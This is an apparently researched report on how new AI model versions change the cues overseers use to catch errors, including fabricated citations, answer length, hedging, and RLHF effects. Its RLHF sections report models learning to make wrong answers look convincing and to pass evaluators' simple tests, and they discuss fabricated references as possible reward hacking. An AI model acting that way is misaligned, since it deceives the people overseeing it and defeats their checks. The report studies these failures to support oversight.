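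In one study, researchers trained simple models on 200 examples to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, then trained new models on 5,000 examples. The new models were better at all three tasks, but their compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. A score of 0.40 means the new model got 60% of the cases wrong that the old model had got right.

A high compatibility score can be misleading when both models are accurate. Suppose the old model gets 10 of 200 answers wrong, and the new one gets only 4 wrong, all on questions the old model got right. The compatibility score is 186/190, or 98%, but what the overseer learned about the old errors may not help them find any of the new ones.

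Developers can make updates more compatible by changing what they penalize in training:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old model got right

A mistake on a case the old model got right counts 1 + λ times as much as any other mistake. Bansal and colleagues found that developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but that high compatibility reduced accuracy more. The method also preserves only the model's correct answers. A new model could answer the same questions correctly and still hedge in different places, so a developer who wanted to preserve surface cues would have to measure them separately.

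### Changes in citations and length

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for academic references and searched three databases for the 69,557 they gave. The share that Naser classed as made up fell from 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% for GPT-5-mini, but rose from 48.8% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. In a check of 75 references classed as made up, 8 turned out to be real. Overseers who judged GPT-5-mini by their experience with GPT-4o-mini would therefore be too suspicious of its references, and those who expected Claude Haiku 4.5 to be better than Haiku 3.5 would be too trusting.

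Recent models still make up many references. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found made-up references in 35.3% of responses from models first released in 2026. Rates differed widely between models. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made up 13.0% of its references, while one of OpenAI's open-weight models made up 89.2%. An overseer who changes models therefore has to relearn how far to trust the references.

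Newer models may also cite more often. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared 2025 models from DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen with their 2026 successors. The successors cited far more, and in every pair the number of made-up references per response grew, even where the share of references that were made up did not. The paper suggests that developers now train models with search tools and reward them for citing what they find, and that the models keep citing when they have no tools. It presents this only as a hypothesis because the model generations differ in many other ways.

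Answers have been getting longer too. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites a finding by the research group Epoch AI that average output on benchmark questions was growing about 2.2-fold a year for ordinary models and 5-fold for reasoning models. The trend is weaker on questions that need only a short reply, where *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.21 between a model's release date and unnecessary length.

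How much this matters depends on how overseers use length. If every answer became twice as long, an overseer who checks the longest 40 of 200 would still check the same ones. But an overseer who has learned to check answers over 300 words would now also flag every answer that used to have 150 to 300 words, and might run out of time before finishing the queue.

Overseers may not know that a model has changed. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) checked 40 models that were supposed to stay fixed and found that answer length was stable for only 8. Answers from one version of GPT-4 shrank by about 4% a month for more than six months, about 23% in total. The analysis adjusted for the length of users' questions, but a change in what people asked about could still explain part of the drop. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes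 a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed.

Some cues carry over to new models. Naser trained a program to spot made-up references from their text alone, without looking them up. It had an AUROC of 0.876 in ordinary testing and 0.834 on models left out of its training. All ten models made up references more often when asked for recent work than for foundational work, by 12 to 24 percentage points. An overseer who learned to be more careful with recent references could probably apply that lesson to a new model.

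There is less evidence on hedging. Nobody seems to have measured how well hedging or length predicts error in both a model and its direct successor, which is what an overseer would most need to know.

### Training on human approval

Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. The developer then trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices by giving each answer a score:

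probability that people choose A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Finally, the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. Raters who can't check everything choose partly by appearance, so the reward model learns to score appearance too. The language model can then score higher by getting more answers right or by making wrong answers look right.

Suppose a model gets 10 of 200 answers wrong, and 6 of the 10 look suspicious. An overseer who checks every suspicious answer carefully will miss 4 errors. Now suppose training corrects 3 of the 6 suspicious errors and makes the other 3 look fine. The model now makes only 7 errors, but the overseer misses all 7.

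Training could even reverse a cue, so that hedging becomes a sign of accuracy instead of error. This could happen if raters mark down hedged answers except when they can see that the answer is right, because training would then remove more hedges from wrong answers than from right ones.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes errors harder to spot. In one task, 35 people had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long text, along with its argument for that answer. In the other, 10 students had ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run and test. The researchers trained one version of the question-answering model with a reward model built for this task, and another with a reward model built from general votes on chatbot answers.

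| Task | Wrong verdicts before RLHF | Wrong verdicts after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more answers after the models were trained, although the models were hardly more accurate. The evaluators put in at least as much effort, spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and writing slightly more tests for them.

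The training seems to have removed signs that people had used to spot errors. Before training, the question-answering model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves, for example by defending one option and then concluding that the other was correct. After training, the arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. Contradictions had also helped people resist wrong answers in Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' experiment.

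The programming model learned to get past people's checks as well. Its wrong programs often passed all three to five tests an evaluator wrote, whereas the earlier model's wrong programs usually failed the first test. Training had rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each program, and evaluators tended to write simple tests. So learning how to check may not fully protect overseers if a model has been rewarded for passing the same kind of check.

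### Was the experiment realistic?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute these findings in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that Wen and colleagues' code had cut the texts so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable during training. The reward model didn't see the text. Under these conditions, the language model could learn to sound right but not to answer correctly.

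Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward. They used a newer model that reasoned before answering, and they gave both models the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the texts again but kept the other changes, the model learned little.

The second version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes Wen and colleagues' reply that many companies also have to shorten texts in training. They had withheld the text from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to read long sources.

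The critique is strong evidence against treating the question-answering percentages as typical of RLHF. But Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation, so they can't say whether the 28% of answers that were still wrong had become more convincing. They also examined the programming task less closely. The code for that task cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

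Results on both sides suggest that the outcome depends on whether models are rewarded for being correct. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness, accuracy improved, and the remaining errors misled people far less often. Wrong answers are therefore most likely to become convincing on tasks where raters can't easily check the answer, which are also the tasks where overseers depend most on surface cues.

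### What reward models prefer

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured how style affects reward models' scores. They rewrote answers to add length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness while trying to keep everything else the same. The reward models scored the version with a list higher 89.5% of the time and the longer version higher 60.1% of the time.

Some of these preferences came from people. In the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers contained a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it just 54.4% of the time. Yet on the rewritten answers, the reward models disagreed with what most people chose about jargon more than half the time. A slight preference among people can apparently become much stronger in the reward model.

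Such preferences may help explain why models make up citations. A made-up reference looks as good as a real one to a rater who doesn't look it up. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) aims to test this explanation by comparing the same models at successive stages of training. Some of the questions it puts to the models have no answer, so any source a model cites for them must be wrong.

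*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of answers with the top satisfaction rating to more than 80%, but also increased unverified claims and vague qualifiers. If a model uses these qualifiers because they please people, an overseer can't learn much from them about the model's uncertainty.

Developers know about the preference for length and try to correct it, which can cause new problems. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that an older reward model favoured wordy answers, while some of the best current ones penalized them. Training could therefore push one generation of language models toward longer answers and a later one toward shorter answers.

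*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) showed that correcting one cue can damage another. The researchers trained a small Llama model with RLHF and subtracted points for every token it wrote. Under the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. The AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.72 to 0.65. With that drop, an overseer who checked the 40 least confident answers in a queue of 200 with 10 errors would find about 4 errors instead of 5.

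Without the length penalty, RLHF barely changed the model's confidence, AUROC or trivia accuracy, so training on approval doesn't always weaken this cue. The experiment used one small model, but the evidence is unusually direct because Lamparth and colleagues measured how well the cue predicted error before and after a change in training.

### Can training make hedges more truthful?

Developers can also reward a model for expressing doubt when it is unsure. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) pursues this aim. One of its procedures starts with an answer whose sentences each have a confidence level. A language model rewrites the sentences with phrases that match those levels, then edits the result to sound natural without changing how confident it sounds.

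If models learned to write this way, their hedges would be more useful than the ones Sadi and colleagues measured, but they still wouldn't reveal errors that a model makes confidently. Overseers would also have to notice the improvement, and those who had learned to ignore an earlier model's hedges might ignore the new model's too.

Models can also show doubt by declining to answer. In the study of biomedical references, Claude Opus 4.8 declined half its prompts and had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2% of all responses. But when it answered, the rate was 21.3%.

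### How quickly do people relearn?

In a 1965 experiment that Holzworth summarizes, Peterson, Hammond and Summers had 29 nurses predict a number from three cues and showed them the right answer after every trial. For the first 100 trials, the cues' weights were 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The researchers then reversed them to 0, 1/3 and 2/3. The nurses put the cues in the right order within the first 20 trials, but after the reversal they took until the third block of 20 trials to do so.

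A learner who followed the delta rule at a constant rate would show the same delay after a reversal, so the delay doesn't necessarily mean that people resist changing their minds. Someone who starts with no opinion ranks the cues correctly as soon as the strongest cue gains a little weight. After a reversal, the cue that used to be strongest has to lose half its weight, and the previously useless cue has to gain as much, before the ranking is right.

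In three experiments, Speekenbrink and Shanks (*Learning in a changing environment*) found that people responded to both sudden and gradual changes in what cues meant. They found no sign that people adapted to the two in different ways, and participants had good insight into what they had learned. This is encouraging for overseers, who may face a sudden change when a new model arrives and a gradual one when a model's behavior shifts over time but its name stays the same.

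An overseer who makes 40 checks a day sees 60 outcomes in a day and a half. But the nurses had only three cues to consider and saw every outcome, and their best cue was far stronger than hedging. For a cue as weak as hedging, with 5% of answers wrong, even an overseer who keeps careful records needs 550 to 1,700 checks, depending on how they choose what to check. If a new model arrives every three months, the overseer can make about 2,600 checks on each, so relearning this one cue would take between a fifth and two thirds of that time.

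The task is harder when the model is more accurate. If only 2% of answers were wrong and the model still hedged the same shares of its right and wrong answers, the evenly split method would need about 1,300 checks, which would take half of the three months.

An employer could shorten this delay by keeping a few thousand questions with known answers, similar to the overseers' real work, and putting them to each new model before anyone uses it. Overseers can also get an early warning, without checking any answers, by counting how often the model hedges. If the rate suddenly drops from 24 answers in 200 to 12, the count would probably reveal the change within a day or two. Overseers would then know to test their old rule again, though the count wouldn't show what the remaining hedges mean.
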